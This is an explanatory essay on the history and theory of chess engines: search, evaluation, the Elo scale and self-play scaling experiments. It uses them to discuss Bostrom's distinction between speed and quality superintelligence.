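# What the history of chess engines shows about speed versus quality superintelligence

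## How chess engines work, and what speed and quality mean here

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) laid out the basic design. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and some years later engines on phones were playing at championship strength. Engines improved for two reasons. Computers became faster, so the same program could examine more positions before it had to move, and programmers wrote better programs, which found better moves on the same computer. Because some old programs still run and a chess game has a clear result, experimenters can put an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old computer, and count the points.

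Forecasters of artificial intelligence care about this record because it bears on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Bostrom described three forms of intellect far beyond the human one. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*).

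*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay that predates the book, put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one, but added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more. Speed and quality are hard to compare. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of the book, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Speed is easy to quantify, since a person running at ten times normal speed should find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. But according to the guide, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intelligence by ten.

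The AI researcher Paul Christiano studied chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) because it has an unusually long history and clear, consistent measures of performance, though he conceded that it is not the domain most relevant to future AI. One commenter objected that a long, smooth record is a reason for caution, because a field where progress came in one sudden jump would never have produced one.

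### How an engine picks a move

The legal moves from any position lead to new positions, and the replies to those lead to more, forming a branching structure called the game tree. A ply is one move by one side, and programmers measure search depth in plies. Each position the program examines is a node. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. No computer can follow the tree to the end, so the engine has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is.

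That estimate, called the evaluation, is a number for how good a position is, which the engine computes without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts half a point for each pawn that is weak in certain ways, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, one of Black's pawns is weak because it is stuck behind another on the same file (a doubled pawn), and White has five more legal moves than Black. White's score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, an advantage worth about two pawns. Later engines used many more terms, and programmers tuned the weights by playing huge numbers of test games, but the form stayed much the same until neural networks arrived.

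A formula like this is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, though that lead lasts only one ply. Engines therefore play out captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet before applying the formula.

Search combines the evaluations. Take a tiny tree in which White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation gives the nine resulting positions these values, in pawns, from White's side:

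| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | What Black will allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 6 | 3 |
| B | 2, 8, 5 | 2 |
| C | 7, 5, 1 | 1 |

The best position for White in the table is the 8 under move B, but Black won't allow it. Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so White chooses the row whose lowest number is highest, which is move A. Alternating between maximizing and minimizing in this way is called minimax.

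Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. It evaluates the three positions under A and finds that A guarantees White 3. It then tries the first reply to B and finds a 2. Black can therefore hold White to 2 or less after B, which is worse for White than A, so the search skips the other two replies. Under C, the first two values, 7 and 5, are both above 3, so the search has to evaluate the third, 1, which rules the move out. It has now evaluated seven of the nine positions. The engine would play A whatever order it searched in, but it would have evaluated only five positions if it had tried Black's best reply to C first, and all nine if it had taken White's moves in the order C, B, A.

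Move ordering therefore matters a great deal. Engines order moves well by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, using the results of each search to sort the moves for the next. They also keep a large table of positions already searched, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to look at roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes this effect using the effective branching factor, the factor by which the number of nodes grows when the search goes one ply deeper. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, and the cut-offs alone bring the factor down to about 6. To get below that, the engine has to drop moves, or search them less deeply, without proof that they are irrelevant.

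Shannon had already argued for selective search. A program that follows every move to a fixed depth, which Shannon called type A, would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side, even at a microsecond per position, and would still play weakly. A type B program would follow forcing lines further and skip pointless ones. Regan credits two such techniques with much of the progress in software. In late move reductions, the engine searches the first few moves on its sorted list to full depth and the rest to a smaller depth. In null-move pruning, it lets one side skip a turn; if that side's position is still good enough to justify a cut-off, the engine abandons the line. Reduced depth can make the engine miss a checkmate for several rounds of search, and the null-move test misleads in positions where any move would hurt the player making it. Even so, reductions can bring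 the effective branching factor under 2.

A faster computer gains more depth when the branching factor is lower. With a factor of 35, a machine 1,000 times faster searches about two plies deeper. With a factor of 6 it searches about four plies deeper, and with a factor of 2 about ten.

Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort among moves differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number for the expected result of the game. A network that proposes likely good moves is called a policy network, and the single number serves as the evaluation. The search makes many passes down the tree, at each node favouring moves with a high probability from the network, a high average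 value so far and few earlier visits. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average for every move on the path. After the last pass, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

If the evaluation had wrongly scored the 3 under move A as −5, minimax would carry that error to the top of the tree, and the engine would play B. Averaging over thousands of positions would dilute the error. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is one reason Monte Carlo tree search may suit neural networks, whose evaluations are powerful but occasionally far off.

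### The Elo scale

Chess players and engine developers measure strength on the scale that Arpad Elo designed for human tournaments. Count a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If one player's rating lies D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 64%, one rated 200 points higher 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%. Solving the formula for the rating difference gives D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score in a match. A score of 75% therefore implies a difference of 400 × log10(3), or about 190 points.

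*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, a 2020 announcement from the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, reports 60,000 games between two versions that differed only in how they evaluated positions. The new version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 63%, which corresponds to a 93 Elo advantage.

A second test in the same announcement shows how Elo can understate improvement when engines draw often. With more time and eight processor threads per engine, the new version won nearly five games for each one it lost, compared with fewer than three in the first test. The measured gain was still slightly smaller, at 89 Elo, because the share of draws rose from 45% to 61%. Strong engines draw many of their games, and draws reduce rating differences. Regan considers an engine that could draw half its games against a perfect player and lost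 the rest. The perfect player would score 75%, so no opponent could earn a rating more than about 190 points above the engine's by playing it. Large improvements in play may therefore produce only small Elo gains near the top, and a flattening rating curve does not by itself show that engines have stopped getting better at chess.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within a group of players who play one another. Adding 500 points to everybody on a list would not change any prediction. Regan notes that the ratings of the world chess federation and of national bodies such as the American one have drifted apart, and that games between computers do not connect to the human system at all. So an engine rated 3,200 on a computer list is not necessarily 400 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2,800 on the human list. Ratings within the computer lists can mislead too, because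 the Stockfish developers test new versions against old ones, and Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, warns that such self-testing inflates the gains. Adding up forty years of improvements from different lists is therefore likely to give a wrong total. A match between two programs under stated conditions is much better evidence.

### Speed and quality in an engine

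In chess, speed means running the same program with more nodes or more time for each move, and quality means finding better moves with the same nodes or time. Collective superintelligence corresponds roughly to adding processors that work in parallel. Regan reports that engines get less than the full benefit of each extra core, so an engine gains less from eight processors than from one processor eight times as fast.

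The translation is serviceable, but it is not clean. Consider a programmer who adds alpha-beta to a plain minimax program. By the definition just given this is a gain in quality, because the program now plays better moves in the same time. At any fixed depth, though, it plays exactly the moves it played before. It just gets to them sooner, as it would on a faster computer. For an imaginary game with 35 legal moves in every position, the savings under perfect ordering are easy to work out:

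| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, alpha-beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 613 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | about 21,000 |

Nobody would say the improved program understands chess better. Selective pruning is harder to classify, because choosing which moves deserve attention is a large part of what people mean by understanding the game. Shannon cites an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud over a position. In the case Shannon reproduces, the master looked at 16 lines and 44 positions in total. Choosing a good move after looking at so few positions requires knowing which of the many others to ignore. So "better search" can mean anything from bookkeeping to something close to insight, and a claim that software improved an engine's quality means little unless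 we know what the programmers changed.

Evaluation also makes speed and quality hard to separate, because better judgement usually takes longer. When Stockfish gained a small neural network for evaluation, the chess site Lichess had to recalibrate its analysis service. It found that the new version examined about 2,250,000 nodes in the time the old one took to examine 4,000,000, so each node took nearly 80% longer.

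Developers can therefore compare evaluations fairly in two ways. In an equal-nodes test, both versions examine the same number of positions, so the score shows how much better the new judgements are. In an equal-time test, the slower evaluation examines fewer positions, so the score shows whether its better judgements outweigh the lost search. The Stockfish match used equal time, so the 93 points already account for the network's slower speed. Developers use equal nodes when the evaluations run at the same speed, as networks of the same size from one training run do. For example, a 2021 development note on NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* describes picking the best network from a run by its Elo at 20,000 nodes per move.

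Comparing programs at equal nodes isn't a sensible test when their designs differ. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero did far more computation per node than Stockfish, so treating their nodes as equal would overstate AlphaZero's advantage. Equal time is also an imperfect comparison here because the two programs ran on different kinds of chips. Depth is no better as a common unit, because programs can count it differently. Regan mentions that a reported depth of 10 in the engine Rybka matched a depth of 13 or 14 in other programs.

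### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier allows a comparison across all of these cases. It is the factor by which a weaker program's computing must increase for it to play as well as a stronger one. To find it, an experimenter keeps doubling the weaker program's time until the match comes out even. If that happens at 16 times the original time, the stronger program's advantage in quality is equivalent to a 16-fold advantage in speed. Regan cites a match in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. For that pair of programs, on that hardware, the multiplier was more than 50.

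People who study progress in AI use the same idea, but they usually apply it to the computing used to train a system, while in chess it normally applies to the computing used to choose a move. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a curve of capability against computing that shifts to the left when the software improves. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, defines a "compute-equivalent gain" as the ratio of the computing that the old and new methods need to reach the same performance, and notes that this ratio need not be constant. The transformer, the design behind current language models, had a gain of about 6 over an older design in small training runs, and about 28 in runs a hundred times larger.

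Chess multipliers vary in the same way. In the alpha-beta table, the ratio rises from 18 to 21,000 as the search deepens, with no change to either program. When a multiplier is converted from an Elo gain, it also depends on the conversion rate. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one participant estimated that doubling an engine's computing adds around 70 Elo at ordinary thinking times, falling to around 30 after many doublings. A gain of 93 points is equivalent to a computer about 2.5 times faster at the first rate and more than 8 times faster at the second.

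Christiano responded by asking for two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computing power the old engine needs to match it. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's computing power in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's in the second. The multiplier would then be 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one, partly because programmers had adapted their software to bigger machines.

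The second match might also never come out even. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the equivalent point about image-recognition systems. An early model given more computing soon reaches a low performance target, but it may need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a high one. If an old chess engine still loses with the most computing anyone can give it, the experiment yields only a lower bound on the multiplier. If it would lose however much computing it had, the multiplier has no finite value, and no amount of speed would make up for the missing quality.

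## What theory says about searching deeper and judging better

How far an old engine could catch up with a new one by running on a faster computer depends first on how much deeper it would search. That depends on the effective branching factor, which is high enough that extra speed adds little depth.

### Why speed buys so little depth

If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by b, a search to depth d examines about b^d of them. Solving for the depth gives

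depth = log(nodes) / log(b)

A computer that is S times faster examines S times as many nodes in the same time. Search depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the search gets deeper by log(S) / log(b) plies, whether it previously reached depth 5 or depth 25.

| Effective branching factor | Extra plies from a 1,000-fold speedup | Speedup needed for ten extra plies |
|---|---|---|
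| 6 | 3.9 | about 60 million |
| 4 | 5.0 | about 1 million |
| 2 | 10.0 | about 1,000 |

Each further 1,000-fold speedup adds only the same number of plies again, so with a factor of 6 even a computer a billion times faster would search less than 12 plies deeper, or six moves by each player. (How many rating points a ply is worth is a separate matter, which only experiments can settle.)

Lowering b shrinks the denominator. Going from 4 to 2 halves log(b), so the program searches twice as deep with the same number of nodes. A 20-ply search takes about 1.1 trillion nodes when b is 4 and about a million when b is 2, a reduction by a factor of 2^20. That factor is 1,024 at 10 plies and more than a billion at 30.

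Suppose a program with a factor of 4 runs on a computer 1,000 times faster than the one running a program with a factor of 2. Which searches deeper depends on how much time they have:

| Nodes examined on the slow computer | Depth on the slow computer (factor 2) | Depth on the fast computer (factor 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 20 |

The 20-ply figure comes from *Hardware vs Software*, an online argument among chess programmers. A participant called CRoberson used it to argue that much of the progress came from software, putting the branching factor at 4 in the early 1990s and 2 at the time of writing, around 2008. Another participant, Uri Blass, thought software had improved enormously but rejected this argument for it, because programs that prune more play worse at the same depth. That seems right, so the million-fold saving at 20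 plies overstates the gain.

The objection doesn't apply to alpha-beta, which returns the same answer as plain minimax. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out its best case. With w moves in every position and an even depth d, perfect move ordering leaves

2 × w^(d/2) − 1

final positions to evaluate, instead of w^d. To see where this comes from, suppose the right answer is an advantage of one pawn for White. To prove that White can get at least that much, the search needs one good move at each of White's turns but every reply at each of Black's, so the tree branches on only half the plies and ends in w^(d/2) positions. Proving that Black can hold White to one pawn takes another w^(d/2), by the same reasoning with the colours reversed. The two proofs have one final position in common.

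On a tree like this, no move ordering can bring the factor below the best case of about the square root of w, or 6.3 for 40 moves, because any search that guarantees the minimax answer needs both proofs. Programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size. That left little to gain from better ordering, so the later fall from 6 to 2 had to come mostly from pruning without proof.

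### The horizon effect

Searching deeper helps only if the values at the bottom of the tree are sound. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described how stopping at a fixed depth can make them unsound. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) called this the horizon effect, and *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) worked through examples.

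In one of them, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three plies and then follows captures until the position is quiet. It first tries retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn to shut the bishop in, White makes some other move, and the captures that follow show that the bishop is lost. The program then tries attacking a black knight with a pawn. Black's best reply is to capture the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three plies. Black can't capture the bishop immediately, and the pawn advance that traps it is not a capture, so the program never searches it. It scores the line as if White had saved the bishop and lost only a pawn.

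On the next turn the bishop is still doomed, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to push the loss beyond its search depth again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The effect can also make a program use up an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that advancing the pawn immediately forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program advances the pawn and wins the knight. If White first spent two moves repositioning a bishop, the pawn would become a queen and Black could not trade the knight for it. But that gain lies beyond three plies, so it does not affect the program's choice.

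Berliner thought a faster computer would not cure this, because such a position is easy to construct for any search depth. One early remedy was to search two plies further along any line that the program had just come to rate best. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two.

Nevertheless, engines no longer fail on the old examples. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article with new comments, gives a position that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Programs of the time could sacrifice four pawns one by one trying to save the rook, and end up with a draw. Friedel wanted readers to see this for themselves, but the engine on the website won even with a thousandth of a second per move.

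Berliner's thesis also shows how the branching factor limits how far ahead a program can search. The best programs of 1974 searched about 5 plies. Berliner estimated that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, and gave an example of a 19-ply mating combination that nearly every master would solve. Searching 19 plies instead of 5 requires a computer 78 billion times faster if the branching factor is 6, and about 16,000 times faster if it is 2. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, had a branching factor between 1.5 and 3 and regularly searched 10 plies. It still played poor chess, because its chess knowledge covered very little beyond winning and losing material.

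People disagreed about whether deeper search would be enough until the machines' results settled the question. Regan compares two forecasts from 1990. Berliner and colleagues concluded from matches between versions of the same program that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. The team building Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed beyond 30, would earn a rating of 3,400. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts.

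### When searching deeper makes play worse

The horizon effect arises in particular positions, but around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that in some games, deeper search makes a program's decisions worse on average. Nau proved this for an infinite family of games in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980).

The simplest has no draws and two moves in every position. A player who can win always has one winning move and one losing move. A player who is lost has two losing moves. Suppose the evaluation labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, with each error independent of the others. The program searches to a fixed depth, backs up the labels by minimax, and picks at random if both moves come out the same. In a won position, its chance of choosing the winning move works out as follows:

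| Search depth in plies | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

Searching deeper makes the program's choice of move closer to random, because minimax selects extreme values and mistakes are often extreme. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a player with two losing moves appears to be winning 19% of the time, since one wrong label is enough. As these errors accumulate on the way up the tree, both moves at the top become more likely to get the same value. Nau's theorem covers games with any number of good and bad moves per position, apart from a few exceptions, and nearly every evaluation with independent errors. The program's choices keep getting worse with depth as long as the search stops before the end of the game.

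Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount that Beal had hoped to prove that backing up values reduces error, and that he called the opposite result "disappointing". The result also contradicted what happened in chess, where programs that searched deeper kept beating programs that didn't, so the question was what the model had left out.

One omission is that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. According to Sadikov and colleagues, Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, reached this explanation in papers from 1982. If White is a rook ahead, most sensible moves keep the win, and the positions two plies later are also winning. The program then has to misjudge several moves at once before the error reaches the top of the search tree. With two winning moves and the 10% error rate above, it misjudges both only 1% of the time.

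Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) offered a different explanation in *Why Minimax Works*. They argued that searching deeper leads to positions where the evaluation is less likely to be wrong, and that this is enough to remove the pathology even if the game tree has no special properties. In chess, for instance, a slight advantage tends to turn into an extra piece, which even a crude formula can count.

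An experiment by Beal and Martin Smith in 1994 suggests that search also creates some judgement. They replaced the evaluation with random numbers, and the Chessprogramming wiki reports that deeper search still produced better chess. The likely reason is that the program tends to prefer moves that leave the opponent few replies, which is usually good chess. A two-ply search scores each White move by the lowest number among the positions after Black's replies. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of 30 averages 1/31 and the lowest of 10 averages 1/11, so a move that leaves Black fewer replies tends to score higher. Shannon had added a term for the number of available moves to the evaluation by hand, but a program with no chess knowledge beyond the rules gets something similar from searching.

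Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) did find the pathology in real chess, though. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, they tested two endgames and found positions in both where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. According to the summary in Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the risk is greatest when there are many possible moves, when neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and when the evaluation can return only a few distinct values.

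Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured how unforgiving chess is. They took positions where the player to move stood better and used 20-ply Stockfish searches to count how many of the alternatives to the best move would give the opponent the advantage. In 40 to 50% of the positions, more than nine in ten alternatives did. In artificial games where every position was this unforgiving, both minimax and Monte Carlo tree search could get worse with more computing. So forgiveness of mistakes can't by itself explain why chess engines play better with more computing. However, the artificial games drew each evaluation at random from a distribution copied from Stockfish's, so the errors in neighbouring positions were unrelated. A real evaluation's errors depend on features that neighbouring positions share, and that difference probably matters a great deal.

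### Unlimited speed and perfect play

Nau's decline stops when the search reaches the end of the game, because the program no longer has to estimate anything. This is the basis of an argument that speed can replace any amount of quality. The rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so chess is finite, and every position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play. A program that searches every line to its end will find out which, whether its evaluation is Shannon's formula or a random number generator.

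So if two engines differ only in their evaluation, the compute multiplier between them must be finite, because with enough computing the weaker one would play perfectly and the stronger one could not beat it. An engine that permanently discards some moves, for example because of a misleading null-move test, may never play perfectly, however much computing it has. Perfect play secures the best result against best replies, but it doesn't necessarily exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. In a drawn position, a program that classifies positions only as wins, draws or losses has no basis for choosing a difficult draw, which a weak opponent would lose, over an easy one.

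Programmers have put the argument into practice for small parts of chess. They start from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and work backwards until they have the result of every position. Regan describes tables that cover all positions with up to seven pieces, fill 140 terabytes and include a forced mate that takes 545 moves. Building the tables requires no chess knowledge beyond the rules, yet they have revealed mistakes in what human experts believed. Players had taken for granted that a rook defending against a queen must stay close to its king. Ken Thompson's table for that endgame showed that the rook can often move far from its king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with the queen against Thompson's program and failed. After extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one allowed.

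Anyone watching those games would have credited the program with a deeper understanding of the endgame, but its play came entirely from exhaustive computation. This was feasible with only four pieces on the board, but a full game starts with 32. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish's speed against AlphaZero, a computer would need more than 10^27 years to examine each of them once.

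Better judgement can't always get around this, according to complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. The theory covers chess on an N × N board with correspondingly more pieces, where the problem is to decide which side wins from a given position. Regan explains that without a 50-move rule, this problem is complete for exponential time. Researchers can translate any computation that takes exponential time into a position on a moderately large board, so that one side wins exactly when the computation gives a particular answer. A method that judged all such positions quickly would also finish all those computations quickly, which is provably impossible for some of them. With a generalised 50-move rule, the problem is complete for polynomial space, a class for which nobody knows a fast method.

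These results constrain quality just as much as speed. If no fast method can be right about every position on large boards, then no evaluation that is quick to compute can be perfect on them. The results are also weaker than they sound, because they concern the hardest positions as the board grows without limit, while real chess has 64 squares. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against using such results to argue that AI must stay weak, points out that they leave out constant factors and approximate answers. Two players can face the same exponential growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in strength, since a player only needs to make smaller mistakes than the opponent to win.

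The essay also uses an ant to illustrate how little it can mean for something to be possible in principle. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. A chess program is better placed because it already has a procedure for finding correct moves, minimax, and lacks only the time to run it.

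In chess, then, enough speed will make up for any weakness in evaluation, but the computation needed can grow exponentially with the standard of play.

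## Experiments that change only an engine's speed

Experimenters usually use self-play to measure how many rating points an extra ply is worth. An engine plays a copy of itself that is allowed more depth, nodes or time, so the two sides differ only in speed.

### Belle against Belle

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Monty Newborn suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. He compared how many nodes different programs examined in three minutes with their tournament results, as Heinz recounts in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000). This comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because the teams with the fastest machines may also have written the best programs.

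Ken Thompson avoided this problem by having Belle, then the world computer champion, play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. He ran a 20-game match for each step from depth 3 to depth 8. The depth-4 version scored 16 points (80%) against the depth-3 version, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo. The depth-5 version scored 14.5 points (72.5%) against the depth-4 version, a lead of 168 Elo. Over all five matches, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo.

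This fits Newborn's rule almost exactly. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, each extra ply takes log2(5.5), or 2.46, doublings of speed, which at 100 points per doubling should add 246 points. The agreement must be partly luck, though, because if the deeper side scores 75% over 20 games, the error formula that Heinz uses gives a range of about 40 to 480 points for its true lead.

In Thompson's second experiment, every version from depth 4 to depth 9 played 20 games against every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply. Ratings followed Newborn's rule until about 2,000 and then rose more slowly. Looking back in 2005, Thompson said the curve had to flatten eventually, but that Belle was still on the steep part and nobody could tell where the flattening would start.

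Robinson (1995) extrapolated from Thompson's results anyway in *Speculation*, taking them to mean that each doubling of speed adds about 40 points above a rating of 2,500. The paper's example was a successor to Deep Thought that better chips and about a thousand processors would make 7,500 times faster. That is nearly 13 doublings, or just over 500 points, which would put the machine somewhere near 3,000.

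Other teams got numbers like Thompson's from their own programs. Phoenix gained 228 points per ply, The Turk about 200 and Berliner's HiTech 195. Lotech, a version of HiTech with less chess knowledge, gained 232. None of these experiments showed the gains clearly shrinking by depth 9. As late as 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace) described Elo as rising by a fixed amount each time a chess program's speed doubles.

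Heinz thought the early experiments were too small to confirm or rule out diminishing returns. Their fixed-depth matches had 16 to 80 games each, and he calculated that at least 1,000 were needed to detect the effect. He therefore ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each with the commercial engine Fritz 6.

| Search depths in plies | Deeper side won | Draws | Deeper side lost | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
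| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

Here the slowdown is clear. The deeper side kept losing about one game in nine, but many of its wins turned into draws.

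### How often another ply changes the move

In 1985 Newborn proposed a way to study search depth without playing games. If an engine picks the same move at depth 11 as at depth 10, the extra ply did not affect its play. Newborn counted how often Belle's preferred move changed as it searched 447 positions to 11 plies. The counts closely tracked Thompson's match results.

When the same method was used on later programs, the rate of move changes surprisingly hardly declined at greater depths. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From ply 9 onwards, each further ply still changed Crafty's move in 15 to 17% of positions. Heinz found much the same with his own program, DarkThought, and the rate was still about 15% when he later searched to 16 plies.

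This can be consistent with the Fritz matches, because a changed move isn't always a better one. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results*, separated "fresh" best moves, which the program had not chosen at any earlier depth, from returns to an earlier choice. Returns typically happen when several good moves have nearly equal scores and alternate as the program's first choice. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* gives DarkThought's counts for 130 of the positions. Going from one ply to two changed the move in 50 of them, always to a fresh one. Going from 12 plies to 13 changed it in 15 (12% of the positions), and to a fresh move in only 7 (5%). Even a fresh move gains little if it is only slightly better than the old one.

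### Doubling nodes and time

Because depth is a poor common unit for modern engines, testers now usually double the nodes or the time. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, did this twelve times with the engine Houdini 3, playing about 5,000 games at each of the fastest settings and about 1,000 at the slowest. These are six of the twelve matches:

| Nodes per move | Elo gain from doubling | Draws | Wins per loss |
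|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 38% | 5.2 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% | 4.8 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 4 million to 8 million | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |

The twelve doublings make the engine 4,096 times faster and add about 2,000 points in total. The first four make it only 16 times faster but add just over half of those points.

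Other engines show the same pattern with different numbers. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion of tests with 3,000 games per step, Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling and 51 from the eighth. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another forum discussion, reports that the weaker engine Gaviota gained around 125 points per doubling, compared with 81 for Komodo.

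Laskos also offered a rule of thumb for Houdini, in which N is the number of nodes per move:

Elo gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

Since depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, the formula implies that the value of a doubling falls with the square of the depth. The gains from endless doublings therefore have a finite sum, which implies a highest possible rating. Laskos put it at about 4,870 using a more elaborate curve, and another forum member got about 4,550 by summing the simple formula. The Komodo results suggested that doubling would stop helping at 3,700 to 3,800. All three estimates refer to the same rating list, and they span more than 1,000 points depending on the engine and the curve.

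The gain from each doubling of nodes falls most steeply for Stockfish 8. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) started the engine at 17.5 million nodes per move and repeatedly halved that number. The lowest doubling, from 4,300 nodes to 8,500, gained 335 points. The last four doublings gained 35, 28, 20 and 14 points, with the 14 coming from the step between 8.7 million and 17.5 million nodes.

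The figure of 14 comes from only 100 games, too few to distinguish it from zero or from 40. Hippke's sample command also doesn't load a set of opening positions. If the actual matches were run the same way, every game began from the normal starting position, from which strong engines mostly draw.

*Useful data*, a page of measurements on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports a much larger gain from the developers' own test. One copy of the engine had 60 seconds per game, plus a little for each move, and the other had eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. At a million nodes per second, the two copies would have searched very roughly 1.5 million and 12 million nodes per move. Hippke's top three doublings cover about the same range but add up to only 62 points. The two tests may have used different versions of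 Stockfish, but the gap is so large that 14 is probably much too low.

Even in the developers' tests, extra time helps less in longer games. Giving the program eight times as much time adds about 393 points in 10-second games, nearly twice the gain in 60-second games. Making the program 1% faster adds 2.1 points in the short games and 1.4 in the long ones.

### Eight processors or one fast one

The Stockfish developers also measured how much less an engine gains from extra processors than from extra speed. In their 60-second games, eight processor threads beat one by 179 points, while eight times the thinking time gave an advantage of 218. If each doubling of time adds the same number of points, 179 points correspond to about 2.5 doublings, so the eight threads played as well as one processor about 5.5 times as fast.

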